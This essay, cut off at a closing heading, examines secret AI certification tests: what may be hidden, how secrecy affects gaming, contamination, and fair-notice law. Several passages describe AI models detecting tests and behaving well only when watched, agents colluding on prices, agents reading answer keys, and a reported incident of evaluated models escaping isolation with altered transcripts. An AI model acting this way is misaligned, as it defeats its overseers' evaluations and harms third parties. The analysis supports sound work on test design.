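# Secret certification tests: fair notice, reproducibility and accountability

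## What is a secret certification test, and what can be kept secret?

A certification test decides whether a system gets an approval, a licence, a label or permission for release. The test is secret when the tester hides some part of it from the system's developer, the public or both. The SAT, the American college admissions exam, is roughly similar in that candidates can study the published specifications but do not see the questions before test day. The case for hiding questions is stronger in AI, because a model exposed to the test material during development (known as contamination) can score well from memory.

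However, a hidden test is harder to check. Critics say that developers should know the criteria they must meet, that outsiders should be able to reproduce the results, and that somebody should be able to discover the tester's mistakes and bias. The strength of these objections depends a good deal on which part of the test the tester hides, and people who argue about "secret tests" often have different parts in mind.

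### Certification, benchmarks and audits

NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, quotes a definition of certification as an independent body's statement that a system has met "some pre-established criteria". Certification always requires a test first, though most tests are not used for certification. Licensing makes certification mandatory, so a system cannot be sold without a certificate. The tester is the body that builds or runs the test. The certifier acts on the result and may be a different organisation.

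The result of a certification test has a consequence attached, unlike that of a research benchmark or an audit, though all three can use the same questions. A research benchmark such as MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions, gives a score for comparing models, and nobody has to act on a bad one. An audit gives findings, which others may or may not act on.

A California bill moved between these categories as its drafters changed the legal consequence of an assessment. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, reproduces the official summaries of successive drafts. Under an early draft, private organisations would have certified AI models. If the developer of a certified model was sued over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that it took reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's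 *SB 813* (2026) analyses the draft before the committee in July 2026, which provided for audits of a system against state law or a more demanding published standard. Failing a standard would not by itself have made anyone liable, and the state would not have endorsed any system. The version that became law in September 2026 gives a state agency until 2028 to act on the selection and regulation of expert verification organisations, and its summary does not mention a presumption of reasonable care.

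The line between certification and other testing is less clear in practice. Cruz and Aji (2026) point out in *LLM Olympiad* that benchmark rankings increasingly drive decisions about which models companies deploy and which safety claims people trust, so a benchmark can work as an informal certificate even if nobody designed it as one. Governments also run secret evaluations that do not certify systems. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, keeps its methods confidential, but it is not a regulator and does not aim to designate any system "safe". An American executive order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models but does not authorise mandatory licensing. Evidence from such evaluations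 carries over to certification fairly well, but a developer has more reason to game a test, and stronger grounds for complaint, when its product cannot go on sale without a pass.

### An invented example

In this invented case, a certifier must approve every purchasing agent (an AI program that buys supplies for a company) before its developer may sell it. The worry is that such agents, dealing with one another thousands of times a day, might learn to hold prices down together at the suppliers' expense, without anyone telling them to.

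The tester puts each candidate agent through a hundred runs of a simulated market. The agent buys parts for an imaginary factory alongside a background population of other simulated buyers and sellers, and has to deal with supply shocks such as a port closure or a supplier's bankruptcy. The certifier publishes the criterion, which is that the agent must not collude on prices, and the threshold, which is that the scoring software may flag at most two of the hundred runs. The tester keeps the background population and the supply shocks secret.

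### The layers of a test

A tester could hide more or less than that. The layers below are listed roughly from the outside of the test to the inside, then back out.

| Layer | In the purchasing-agent test |
|---|---|
| Existence of the test | Whether and when a test is taking place |
| Criterion and threshold | No collusion on prices; at most two flagged runs in a hundred |
| Test design | How the scoring tells collusion from hard bargaining, and the evidence that it can |
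| Scenario distribution | Which kinds of rival buyer and supply shock occur, and how often |
| Individual scenarios and seeds | The particular rivals and shocks in each run, and the starting numbers that fix the simulation's random draws |
| Answer key | The prices that independent buyers would have paid in each run |
| Results | The verdict, the number of flagged runs, the logs |
| Tester's identity | Who built the market, and who paid for it |

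A developer that needs a certificate has to apply for one, so the tester can hardly hide the test's existence from it. The test could still be hidden from the system itself. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) warns that AIs trained on a large fraction of the internet might recognise any benchmark, either because they trained on it or because they inferred it from other data. A purchasing agent that recognised the simulated market could bargain honestly there and collude everywhere else. So even a tester that told the developer everything might want each run to look like an ordinary trading day.

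A tester can publish the wording of a criterion but keep its numerical threshold secret. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues distinguish hidden thresholds, which the tester has set but not disclosed, from unspecified thresholds, which the tester has not yet chosen. A developer can try to guess a hidden threshold, but an unspecified one does not exist yet, and the tester can set it after seeing the scores. Under the definition that NTIA quotes, a test with an unspecified threshold would not be certification, because its criteria are not pre-established.

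Keeping the design secret hides what the test measures and the evidence that it does. Truong and colleagues give the example of a benchmark labelled "general intelligence" that mostly tests code generation or factual recall. Outsiders who see only the label and the scores cannot spot the mismatch.

There is less agreement on how much of the scenario distribution to hide. In a shared task, a kind of research competition, the organisers announce the task and its format well in advance and hide only the answers. Cruz and Aji think this lets entrants tailor their systems to a known task. Their proposed Olympiad for language models would also hide the types of task, so entrants would not know whether to expect text extraction, reasoning or something else. The organisers would still publish a syllabus covering the permitted inputs and outputs, the computing budgets, the scoring and what they will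 release afterwards.

Most people picture secret individual scenarios when they hear "secret test", and it matters a lot who the scenarios are kept secret from. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that an evaluator who tests a company's model through its ordinary online interface sends the company every prompt in readable form. Contracts and promises not to log the prompts help only as far as the evaluator trusts the company to keep them. A benchmark can therefore be secret from the public but readable by the company, which has the strongest motive to train on it. Trask and colleagues ran a pilot that avoided this by using isolated hardware to test a Google model on private prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate without showing Google the prompts.

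The remaining layers come up less often. Hiding only the answer key stops a developer from copying answers but not from practising on the questions. Sometimes the developer is the one who withholds results. Cruz and Aji cite the finding that companies tested up to 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and disclosed only the best. Testers seldom hide who they are, but their other business may be hard to see. Truong and colleagues worry about firms that build and run a benchmark and also sell services to the companies they rank, since such a firm could quietly shape the test to favour its clients.

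### Content and design

Truong and colleagues propose dividing a test into content and design. The content is the questions, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether an output matches the key, and the procedure that combines item scores into one number. The design is the property the test is meant to measure and the evidence that the scores track it. They then place well-known evaluations on two axes, how open the design is and how public the content is.

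HELM, Stanford University's evaluation of language models, makes both its content and its design public. It releases its prompts, outputs and scoring scripts, which leaves it more exposed to contamination. SEAL, a set of leaderboards that the data company Scale AI runs on undisclosed datasets, keeps both private. Chatbot Arena's content is private because users type in the prompts and vote between two anonymous models, so nobody knows the next question in advance. The SAT and the face recognition tests run by NIST, the American standards institute, are closer to the combination of private content and public design that Truong and colleagues recommend and call their "North Star".

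The recommendation seems broadly right, but its split between design and content treats scoring inconsistently. Truong and colleagues count the scoring rule as content. They argue that Chatbot Arena's published rating formula encourages developers to optimise for it, and they would keep scoring thresholds hidden. Yet they also list "scoring criteria" among the things a public design should show. This inconsistency does little harm on a leaderboard. In certification, however, the threshold decides who may sell, and a developer told that the design is public will expect it to include the threshold. A clearer division would treat the threshold as part of the criterion, the scoring method as part of the design, and only the particular scenarios, seeds and answer keys as content.

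The scenario distribution is harder to classify, especially in a simulated market. If the background population consists of buyers eager to form a cartel, the test measures whether the purchasing agent turns down an invitation. If the other buyers all bargain independently, it measures whether the agent starts a cartel unprompted. The published criterion is the same in both cases, so a tester that treats the whole background population as "content" and hides it also hides part of what the test measures. The tester could instead publish the kinds of buyer and their rough proportions and hide only the individual buyers, though this would make it easier for developers to tailor their agents to the test.

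Defenders and critics of secret tests disagree partly because they are talking about different parts of a test. Defenders usually want to keep the content secret. Trask and colleagues want to protect prompts, and Cruz and Aji describe their scheme as "surprise in content, predictability in rules". Critics often object to more than hidden content. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) objects that the curator of a private benchmark alone controls access, updates and scoring, and that AI evaluations have no appeals process. A tester could address much of that objection and still keep every question secret.

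People also disagree about how much of a test should be secret. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for as much access as law and ethics allow to the items themselves and to each system's responses, with exceptions for benchmarks that need them. It argues that releasing items can help prevent contamination, because developers who have a record of which items exist can filter them out of their training data. This works less well if a developer cares more about getting a high score than an uncontaminated one. At the other extreme, Truong and colleagues describe a view on which secrecy is the only way to keep a test meaningful and reproducibility comes second. People who hold this view would keep the scoring rubric as secret as the questions.

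### Two reasons for secrecy

One reason to hide a test is to prevent gaming. The other is that some test material is dangerous in itself: a cyber-attack task with a worked solution is, more or less, an attack. The AI Safety Institute gives both reasons in adjacent sentences. It keeps its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and it publishes only some of its results because others contain proprietary, sensitive or national security information. ("Proprietary" brings in a further motive, the protection of the developer's trade secrets.)

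The two reasons for secrecy, preventing gaming and containing dangerous material, call for excluding different people. A tester worried about gaming has to hide the content from developers, since they are the ones who game tests, and hides it from the public mostly because developers can read whatever the public reads. But when the material is dangerous, a developer's security team may be the safest outsiders to show it to, and the ones with the most use for it. The American executive order allows for this by telling agencies to share their classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

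Gaming and danger also justify hiding different parts of a test. Fear of gaming justifies hiding scenarios, seeds and answer keys, because a developer can train on those without making the system any better. It is a weak reason for hiding the criterion, because a developer who learns that agents must not collude, and builds one that really doesn't, has done what the certifier wanted. Danger is a reason for hiding tasks and answer keys too, but also logs and detailed results, which may show how to break into a particular kind of system. Secrecy for this reason can also extend to thresholds. Under the executive order, the classified process also determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency makes that determination. The order doesn't say whether the threshold itself will be classified, and it is hard to see how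 an attacker would use it.

How long material must stay secret depends on why it is secret. If the aim is to prevent gaming, secrecy can end when the tester stops using the material. Cruz and Aji would have entrants freeze their models before the event and would publish every task after scoring. According to Truong and colleagues, NIST often keeps its face data hidden after an evaluation is over. The difference is due to reuse, since a tester that keeps using the same scenario bank (its full stock of scenarios) has to keep that bank secret for as long as it does so. Dangerous material stays dangerous whether or not the test is still in use. An attack on a software flaw loses most of its force once users have installed the fix, which may take months, but there is no obvious point at which instructions for making a weapon stop being dangerous.

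Only the first reason applies to the purchasing-agent test, since reading about an imaginary port closure harms nobody. If the tester writes new shocks each year, it would lose little by publishing last year's. It has more reason to keep the background population secret, because the population is expensive to build and the tester will want to use it again.

### What each party would want to know

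Before applying, the developer of a purchasing agent would want to know what counts as collusion, such as whether its agent may lower its offer because a rival has stopped bidding. It would also want some idea of the range of shocks, so that its agent doesn't fail on a kind of emergency it had no reason to prepare for. After a failure, it would want to see the flagged runs, which are what the tester most wants to keep secret.

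An outside researcher cares less about any one agent and would ask whether a second team, running the same agent through the same market, would reach the same verdict. She would also ask whether the verdict would hold with different seeds or a different mix of rivals. And she would want to check the tester's estimate of what independent buyers would have paid, because the whole test depends on it.

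The public includes the suppliers who would lose money to a cartel and the companies that buy approved agents. Few of them would read a log if they had one, but they would want to know whether a certified agent behaves in a real market as it did in the simulated one, whether every developer faced the same test, how many agents fail, and whether the tester takes money from the firms whose agents it judges.

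## How much gaming does secrecy prevent?

Gaming a test means raising the score without improving the property the tester wants to measure. The developer of a purchasing agent could train it to bargain honestly in the specific port closure and bankruptcy scenarios that the tester uses, and leave it free to collude the rest of the time. Hiding the scenarios makes this harder. But a developer that doesn't know what is on the test may decide that fixing everything costs too much, fix nothing and hope to pass.

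### Announced and unannounced checks

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) used speeding as a metaphor for high-stakes exams. Drivers who know where the police are will slow down there and speed everywhere else. Drivers who don't know might slow down along the whole road, or might speed everywhere because the risk of a fine is too small to deter them.

The same reasoning applies to the purchasing agent. Suppose an agent might collude in any of 100 scenarios and the tester checks 20 of them (these numbers are invented). The developer pays a penalty of 50 for each checked scenario that its agent fails, and it can repair the agent's behaviour in any scenario at a fixed cost per scenario.

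If the tester keeps secret which 20 of the 100 scenarios it will test, each unrepaired scenario has a one-in-five chance of incurring the penalty of 50, for an average of 10. A developer whose repairs cost 8 each will fix all 100, spending 800 to avoid 1,000 in expected penalties. A developer whose repairs cost 12 each will fix none, because fixing all 100 would cost 1,200. If the tester announces the 20, the penalty for leaving any of them unrepaired is certain, so both developers fix those 20 and ignore the other 80.

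| Cost of one repair | Repairs if the 20 are secret | Repairs if the 20 are public |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 20 |
| 12 | 0 | 20 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 |

Secrecy therefore produces 80 more repairs from the first developer and 20 fewer from the second. A certifier that can't tell the two types apart gets more repairs from secrecy if over a fifth of developers have the lower cost. Lazear accordingly advises announcing a test's exact requirements when the people taking it find learning difficult.

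If the tester checks 25 scenarios, or raises the penalty above 60, the developer with repair costs of 12 will fix everything under secrecy too. This favours secrecy in certification, because a developer that fails can't sell its product, and most repairs are cheap compared with that loss.

The calculation assumes that developers are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average costs, and that repairs are separable, meaning that fixing one scenario has no effect on another. Risk-neutrality matters less here than separability, because a developer that fixes nothing is certain to fail exactly 20 scenarios and pay exactly 1,000. But an agent that learns not to collude after a port closure may also stop colluding after a canal blockage, in which case fixing the 20 announced scenarios would also fix some of the other 80.

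Certifiers also don't usually penalize a developer for each flagged scenario. In the hypothetical purchasing-agent test, the agent fails if the scoring software flags more than two of a hundred runs. If the runs are independent draws from a secret distribution, an agent that colludes in 10% of them has about a 0.2% chance of passing. That chance rises to about 12% for an agent that colludes in 5% of runs, 68% at 2%, and 92% at 1%. The developer therefore has a strong reason to reduce collusion to around 1%, but little reason to reduce it further. If the developer knew the hundred runs in advance, its agent could pass no matter how often it colluded in other scenarios.

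### Hiding the weights

A tester could publish everything it measures and hide only how much each measurement counts. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole field if they didn't know which part the exam would cover. They also describe gaming under public weights. Law schools know the weights behind the rankings in *U.S. News* magazine, and some have cut their full-time intake to raise the median test score of the students the rankings include.

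In their economic model, a worker divides effort between two tasks and finds one easier. The employer wants a balance of both but doesn't know which one the worker finds easier. If it publishes a fixed rate of pay for each task, or even a menu of such rates to choose from, it can't get both types of worker, those who find the first task easier and those who find the second easier, to put effort into both tasks. The employer can do better by announcing two possible pay schedules, one favouring each task, and promising to choose between them at random. A worker who dislikes risk will then put some effort into both tasks as insurance.

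The employer has to pay the worker more to put up with the uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent scheme does better than any opaque one if the worker has no private information about which task is easier or isn't risk-averse enough to hedge, or if the employer doesn't value balance between the tasks enough. They also find conditions under which opacity beats every transparent scheme of the linear kind they consider, for example when the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other.

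Certification seems to meet two of these requirements. Developers know where their agents are weak, and a certifier wants those agents not to collude on either long-term contracts or daily purchases. Developers' attitude to risk is harder to judge. A start-up whose only product is waiting for approval will probably hedge, but a large company that can apply again next quarter may not.

Truong and colleagues rely on this model, among others, to defend private test content. They also cite a result by Braverman and Garg (2020) that a decision rule needs some randomness to achieve the best trade-off between accuracy and the effort people spend altering themselves to suit the rule. A hidden test set that changes from one sitting to the next provides such randomness. But the worker in Ederer and colleagues' model knows both possible pay schedules, but not which one will apply. The model therefore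 supports a secret draw from a published range of scenarios much better than it supports a secret criterion.

### When hiding the rule backfires

Research on strategic classification, which studies decision rules whose subjects change themselves in response, has produced results that go the other way. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, consider a bank that chooses a rule for approving loans. Applicants can alter their records to some extent, for instance by holding extra credit cards, and the bank allows for this when it sets the rule. If the bank then hides the rule, applicants guess at it from the results of people they know. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

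err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*),

where *f* is the bank's rule and *f̂* is the applicants' guess. The first term is the bank's error rate when applicants respond to their guess, and the second is its error rate when they respond to the real rule. A positive price means that the bank would have made fewer mistakes by publishing.

A slightly wrong guess can do a lot of damage, as another invented example shows. Suppose applicants with a true score of 50 or more will repay, and anyone can inflate their score by up to 10 points. The bank sets the bar at 60. If it publishes the bar, everyone between 50 and 60 raises their score to 60, nobody below 50 can reach it, and the bank makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that the bank hides the bar and applicants guess that it is 58. Those between 50 and 58 raise their scores only to 58, and those between 58 and 60 do nothing because they think they already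 pass. The two-point error leads the bank to reject everyone with a true score between 50 and 60, all of whom would have repaid.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price of opacity is positive whenever the wrong guess changes the outcome for a share of people more than twice the published rule's error rate. Secrecy can correct a mistake only where the published rule would have made one, so the share of outcomes it corrects can't exceed that error rate. If the share of outcomes that change is more than twice the error rate, most of the changes must be new mistakes.

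They also simulated how applicants would respond, using about 20,000 real loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. Secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant saw only a few past decisions, and still lowered it by about 4 when they saw 4,096. Applicants with few social connections did worse because they had less to learn from. The simulation used the site's own risk scores as a stand-in for whether people would repay.

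Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy reduced the bank's errors. The bank they modelled is what they call "optimistic", which means it designs its rule for applicants who know it and then hides it from them. A bank that could predict applicants' wrong guesses about the rule could design for those guesses instead. Still, *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) also identifies a broad set of conditions under which a firm gains by making its algorithm transparent. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work by Bechavod and colleagues, in which unequal access to past decisions can make outcomes unfair between groups. Something similar could happen in certification if large developers that have submitted many agents could guess the hidden rule better than newcomers.

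In these models, the bank hides the rule itself. The closest equivalent in the purchasing-agent test is the threshold of two flagged runs. If that were hidden, a developer that wrongly guessed the limit was four might stop improving its agent at three flagged runs and fail, even though it could easily have fixed the agent. Hiding a scenario detail, such as the date of an imaginary port closure, doesn't mislead anyone about how good an agent has to be.

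Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue more broadly that governments and companies exaggerate the threat of gaming. (American bank regulators long cited a version of this threat as a reason to hide their stress-test models.) They list several reasons why disclosure may do little harm. People can't change some of the features an algorithm uses, others aren't worth the trouble of changing, and an algorithm may combine so many features that people would have to change several at once. Some features are so obviously relevant that disclosing them tells people nothing new. Disclosure can also lead people to change in ways the decision-maker should want. For example, a borrower who learns that lenders look at late payments and starts paying on time becomes a better risk.

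The reasons that depend on how hard it is to change oneself are less convincing for AI developers than for borrowers. A person can't easily acquire a new employment history, but a developer can retrain a model on whatever the test measures, and training will adjust many features at once. The point about desirable responses applies better to AI, even for individual scenarios, as long as the agent learns something from them that it will also use elsewhere.

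Cofone and Strandburg add that decision-makers have their own interests. An organisation worried about gaming can hide its algorithm or build one that is harder to game, and hiding it may be cheaper. A tester with a poor simulated market can likewise hide it or improve it.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

In the scandal of 2015, Volkswagen was caught gaming a real certification test. Every car sold in the United States must be certified to meet emission standards. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the company's diesel cars met the standards in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Yacobucci (2015) explained in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, written for the Congressional Research Service, that Volkswagen had installed software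 in nearly half a million cars to detect when a test was under way and switch on emission controls that were otherwise inoperative. Daly and Krisher (2015) reported that Volkswagen had fooled the Environmental Protection Agency with the software for seven years.

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA (2015) wrote to manufacturers to announce extra tests. It described the driving cycles and conditions only as ones that "may reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal operation and use". A manufacturer couldn't program a car to recognise a test from that description. Daly and Krisher reported that some of the new tests would be on the road.

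The Volkswagen scandal shows how badly a predictable test can fail. It is weaker evidence that unpredictable tests work, because the EPA made its tests less predictable and more realistic at the same time. A road test might have caught the software even on a published route, at least until Volkswagen reprogrammed the cars to recognise the route.

### Exposed and fresh questions

Researchers can try to measure the value of secrecy by comparing an AI model's score on questions it may have seen with its score on similar questions it can't have seen. Truong and colleagues cite an early example in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones. Ten problems is a small sample, and the recent ones may have been harder.

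Better-controlled comparisons have found smaller gaps. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote new arithmetic problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a public set of grade-school problems. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) reports that accuracy on these problems fell by up to 8% for some families of models and hardly at all for others. For their own audit, Opoku and Banahene took 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from ARC-Challenge, another public benchmark, and rewrote each one in two ways that kept its facts and answer. A rewritten question can be harder than the original for reasons other than exposure, so they also measured the gap on a bank of questions they had kept private.

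None of the five open models in the audit showed an advantage that looked like the result of exposure, but the audit could have missed one. In four of the ten pairings of a model with a benchmark, the data ruled out an advantage of more than about five points, but in others the upper limit was as high as 21 points. The audit's formal rule for declaring a model contaminated detected a planted ten-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits.

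Opoku and Banahene then deliberately contaminated four models by training them on the public wording of a hundred GSM8K questions. Compared with questions they had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. An audit that compares originals with paraphrases would detect only the difference of about six points, so the clean result for the five open models is less reassuring than it looks.

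The 25-point gain is probably the better guide for certification, because a developer that needs a pass has more reason to train on leaked questions than one that wants a good place on a leaderboard. That gain was on arithmetic questions, though, and the gain from a leaked market scenario could be quite different. The 19-point gain on paraphrases suggests that rewording a leaked scenario may not be enough to make it usable again. Opoku and Banahene cite Sun and colleagues (2025), who compared twenty strategies for updating a benchmark and found that no strategy that preserved the meaning of the questions gave a significant improvement across all the benchmarks. Changing a detail, such as moving an imaginary port closure from Rotterdam to Hamburg, is also unlikely to be enough.

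### What a private test set leaves open

Secrecy solves only part of the problem, even if the tester never leaks a scenario. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types according to which precautions fail to stop it, and keeping the test set private stops only the direct type.

| Type | What reaches the model | In the purchasing-agent test | Main remedy |
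|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item | A scenario leaks into the training data | Keep the items private |
| Derivative | The material behind the item | The tester copied a shock from news reports that the model has read | Control the sources, or combine several |
| Temporal | The outcome of an event | The agent must predict a real shortage, but already knows how it ended | Use events still unresolved when training ended |
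| Distributional | The general pattern of the items | The agent has practised on thousands of similar markets | Vary details that shouldn't matter |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | The agent finds the answer key on the tester's computer | Isolate the agent and review its logs |

The taxonomy is an argument about which remedies work against which types of cheating. It doesn't measure how much each type inflates scores, so one type in five may not account for a fifth of all cheating. Direct contamination could easily account for the largest share. The taxonomy's categories are also hard to apply consistently. When two outside coders used them to judge how published evaluations had dealt with contamination, their median agreement was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

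Distributional contamination is a particular worry for simulated markets, because a developer can build its own simulator and train on it indefinitely. This may be harmless, or even desirable, if the agent learns to bargain honestly in general. Angulo and colleagues would check this by having the tester choose in advance some changes that leave the task the same, such as new names and different numbers, and report scores with and without them. If an agent starts colluding when the suppliers have unfamiliar names, it has learned the details of the simulator rather than how to bargain honestly in general.

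Acquired contamination means that the system under test can break the secrecy itself. Sometimes this is easy because the tester has left the solution in a configuration file. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating on a cyber-security benchmark escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company's infrastructure. Angulo and colleagues note that accounts differ on whether the break-in reached an answer key. OpenAI reported in its first disclosure that it had, but an independent investigation concluded that the models were after the scoring system. The investigators also found altered transcripts, so a tester can't count on the logs to reveal such a breach.

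A test also becomes less secret each time the tester uses it. A student leaves the SAT with only what she can remember, as Truong and colleagues point out, but a model's provider can log every prompt. Suppose the tester draws 20 scenarios at random from a bank of 100 each time a developer applies. Unless isolated hardware hides the prompts, the developer will have seen about 67 of the 100 after five applications and 89 after ten. The developer learns still more if the tester reveals which runs its model failed.

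Finally, secrecy doesn't stop a model from recognising a test whose questions it has never seen. Angulo and colleagues leave this out of their taxonomy because recognising a test doesn't reveal its answers. But Volkswagen's software gamed emissions tests just by detecting that they were under way. A model acting as a purchasing agent might recognise a simulation because prices moved too regularly or suppliers went bankrupt too often. A more convincing simulation would help, but the easiest way to make a port closure convincing is to copy a real one, which may well be in the model's training data.

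## What must developers be told before they are tested?

A secret test might be unfair to developers even if nobody could game it. A company may spend months training a purchasing agent, then find that the certifier counts what the company considered ordinary bargaining as collusion. Under the principle of fair notice, a party must be able to learn what a rule requires before being penalised for breaking it. Courts and professional testing bodies have applied this principle for decades, generally requiring that people know the criterion but letting testers keep the questions secret.

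### The argument for fair notice

The argument is that an authority must publish a criterion before penalising people for missing it, because a rule can guide people only if they know what it is. If an official penalises someone under a rule they had no way of knowing, the penalty is arbitrary, since that person could have avoided it only by luck.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave a well-known version of this in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He imagined a king called Rex who writes a legal code, keeps it secret and judges his subjects by it. Fuller listed the failure to publish rules as one of eight ways in which a ruler can fail to make law at all. He thought laws were worth publishing even if only one person in a hundred read them, partly because nobody can criticise a secret law or notice when officials ignore it. Similarly, if a certifier publishes its limit of two flagged runs,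 a rival or a journalist who learns that it approved an agent with three can ask why.

The first step of the argument is weaker for conduct that everyone knows is wrong. No developer needs a warning that its agent shouldn't bribe suppliers. Collusion between purchasing agents is less obviously wrong. American antitrust law generally requires some agreement between competitors, and agents that each learn separately to hold prices down may not have made one, so a certifier that wants to forbid this has to tell developers before testing them.

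One could object to the second step that refusing a certificate isn't a penalty, because the developer loses nothing it already had and the certifier is only protecting the public. But a company that can't sell its only product probably loses more than it would from most fines, and American courts have applied the principle to licences and diplomas as well as to punishments.

None of this entitles a developer to see the test scenarios. A developer who knows that run 37 contains a port closure learns what the tester will check, but not how a purchasing agent should behave. In Lazear's comparison with speeding, drivers can fairly demand to know the speed limit but not where the police are parked.

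### Rules for the public and rules for officials

There is also a case for hiding some of the rules themselves. Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, separates rules that tell the public how to behave from rules that tell officials how to decide. He takes the idea from Jeremy Bentham, who pointed out that "Let no man steal" and an instruction to judges to hang convicted thieves are two laws addressed to different people. Dan-Cohen then imagines the public and the officials in separate soundproof rooms, so that a lawmaker could send each group a different message. He calls this condition acoustic separation.

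The defence of duress shows why a lawmaker might want to tell the public one thing and judges another. If people know that courts will excuse a crime committed under threat, some will give in to threats they could have resisted. If the public couldn't hear what judges were told, the lawmaker could tell the public that threats are no excuse and tell judges to excuse anyone who faced a threat that few could have withstood. Real legal systems can't keep the two audiences completely separate, but Dan-Cohen argues that they come near it by communicating some rules selectively.

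A certifier could similarly tell developers that agents must not collude, but tell only its own staff how to recognise collusion. This is probably the best argument for keeping part of a rule secret, though Dan-Cohen limits his claims to criminal law. He concludes that selective transmission is compatible with the rule of law, but denies that this makes it legitimate.

The duress example seems acceptable largely because the hidden rule is more lenient than the public one. Someone who obeyed the public rule loses nothing when a judge excuses someone else. A certifier could likewise have a private instruction to disregard a flagged run if a simulator fault caused the flag. A private instruction that made the test stricter than the published criterion would be harder to justify, because it would fail developers who had done everything the certifier asked.

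Hidden leniency has its own problem, because developers can find out about it. Dan-Cohen notes that in practice the public and officials can each overhear messages meant for the other. A large developer that hires former testers would soon learn which flagged runs those testers used to overlook, while a start-up without such hires would not.

### What American courts have required

The American case closest to certification, *Hornsby v. Allen* (1964), is about a liquor licence. Lola Hornsby sued the mayor of Atlanta and other officials over how the city handled her application, and the officials claimed broad discretion. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court for part of the American South, agreed that a city could set strict standards, but said it could not pick licensees by "uncontrolled discretion and whim". It said that every applicant should learn what qualifications a licence requires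 and have a reasonable opportunity to show that she meets them. If too many people qualified, the city could raise the standard or limit the number of licences, and choose between equal candidates by lot or by date of application. The court required the city to decide in a proper way, but would not say whether Hornsby should get a licence.

Four years later, another appeals court, the Second Circuit, applied this reasoning to public housing in *Holmes v. New York City Housing Authority* (1968). According to the opinion, the city received about 90,000 applications a year and had room for about 10,000 families. The 31 named plaintiffs had filed 51 applications between them, some as early as 1961. They alleged that the authority had never told any of them in writing whether they were eligible, that it didn't publish most of its admission rules, and that every application lapsed after two years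 whether or not anyone had looked at it. Birath's *Judicial Review of Public Housing Admissions* explains that the court took from *Hornsby* the requirement that officials choose among applicants by "ascertainable standards". Because the authority had asked the courts to dismiss the case before trial, the ruling established that such conduct would violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, but not that the conduct had occurred.

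A regulator can publish a rule and still fail to give notice of what it means. The D.C. Circuit's *General Electric Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1995) concerned the disposal of old transformers containing PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. The regulations allowed companies to flush out the PCBs with a solvent and specified how to dispose of the solvent. General Electric distilled its used solvent, reused the clean part and burned the rest. The agency decided that this extra step broke the rules and fined the company $25,000. The court accepted the agency's reading of the regulations as permissible, but threw out the finding of liability and the fine because a company reading the regulations and the agency's other public statements in good faith could not have identified the requirement with "ascertainable certainty". Different parts of the agency had disagreed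 about what the rule meant.

The Fifth Circuit's *Debra P. v. Turlington* (1981) is more relevant here because it involved an actual test. In 1978 Florida made passing a basic-skills exam a requirement for a high-school diploma. By May 1979, about 20% of black seniors in the state's public schools had not passed it, compared with 1.9% of white seniors. The state's own task force admitted that students in the class of 1979 had learned of the new requirement "at the eleventh hour and with virtually no warning". The court held that this schedule violated due process.

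The court went further and held that Florida could not withhold diplomas until it proved that the exam covered what its schools taught. The state had conceded that it had not tried to find out. An official testified that the education department had assumed the schools were teaching the material, and one teacher said he didn't get through the whole textbook. The court did not object to unfamiliar questions, since a question may ask students to apply what they know and need not take the form in which they learned it.

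When the Fifth Circuit declined to rehear the case, Judge Tjoflat dissented, complaining that the state would now have to show that it had taught the material "and perhaps taught well". Florida met this burden when another appeals court upheld a finding that its schools did teach the tested skills, as Walton (1984) reported in *Education Week*. By late 1983, at least 19 states had a similar exam.

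*Debra P.* demands timely notice and proof of teaching, and the first carries over better to AI. A certifier that changes its criterion a week before the test leaves a developer no time to retrain its agent. Florida had to prove it had taught the material because it made children attend school, chose the curriculum and then tested them on it. A certifier doesn't train the purchasing agents it tests. At most, the demand for proof of teaching suggests that a developer should have some way to prepare, such as a practice version of the simulated market.

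### The case about the questions themselves

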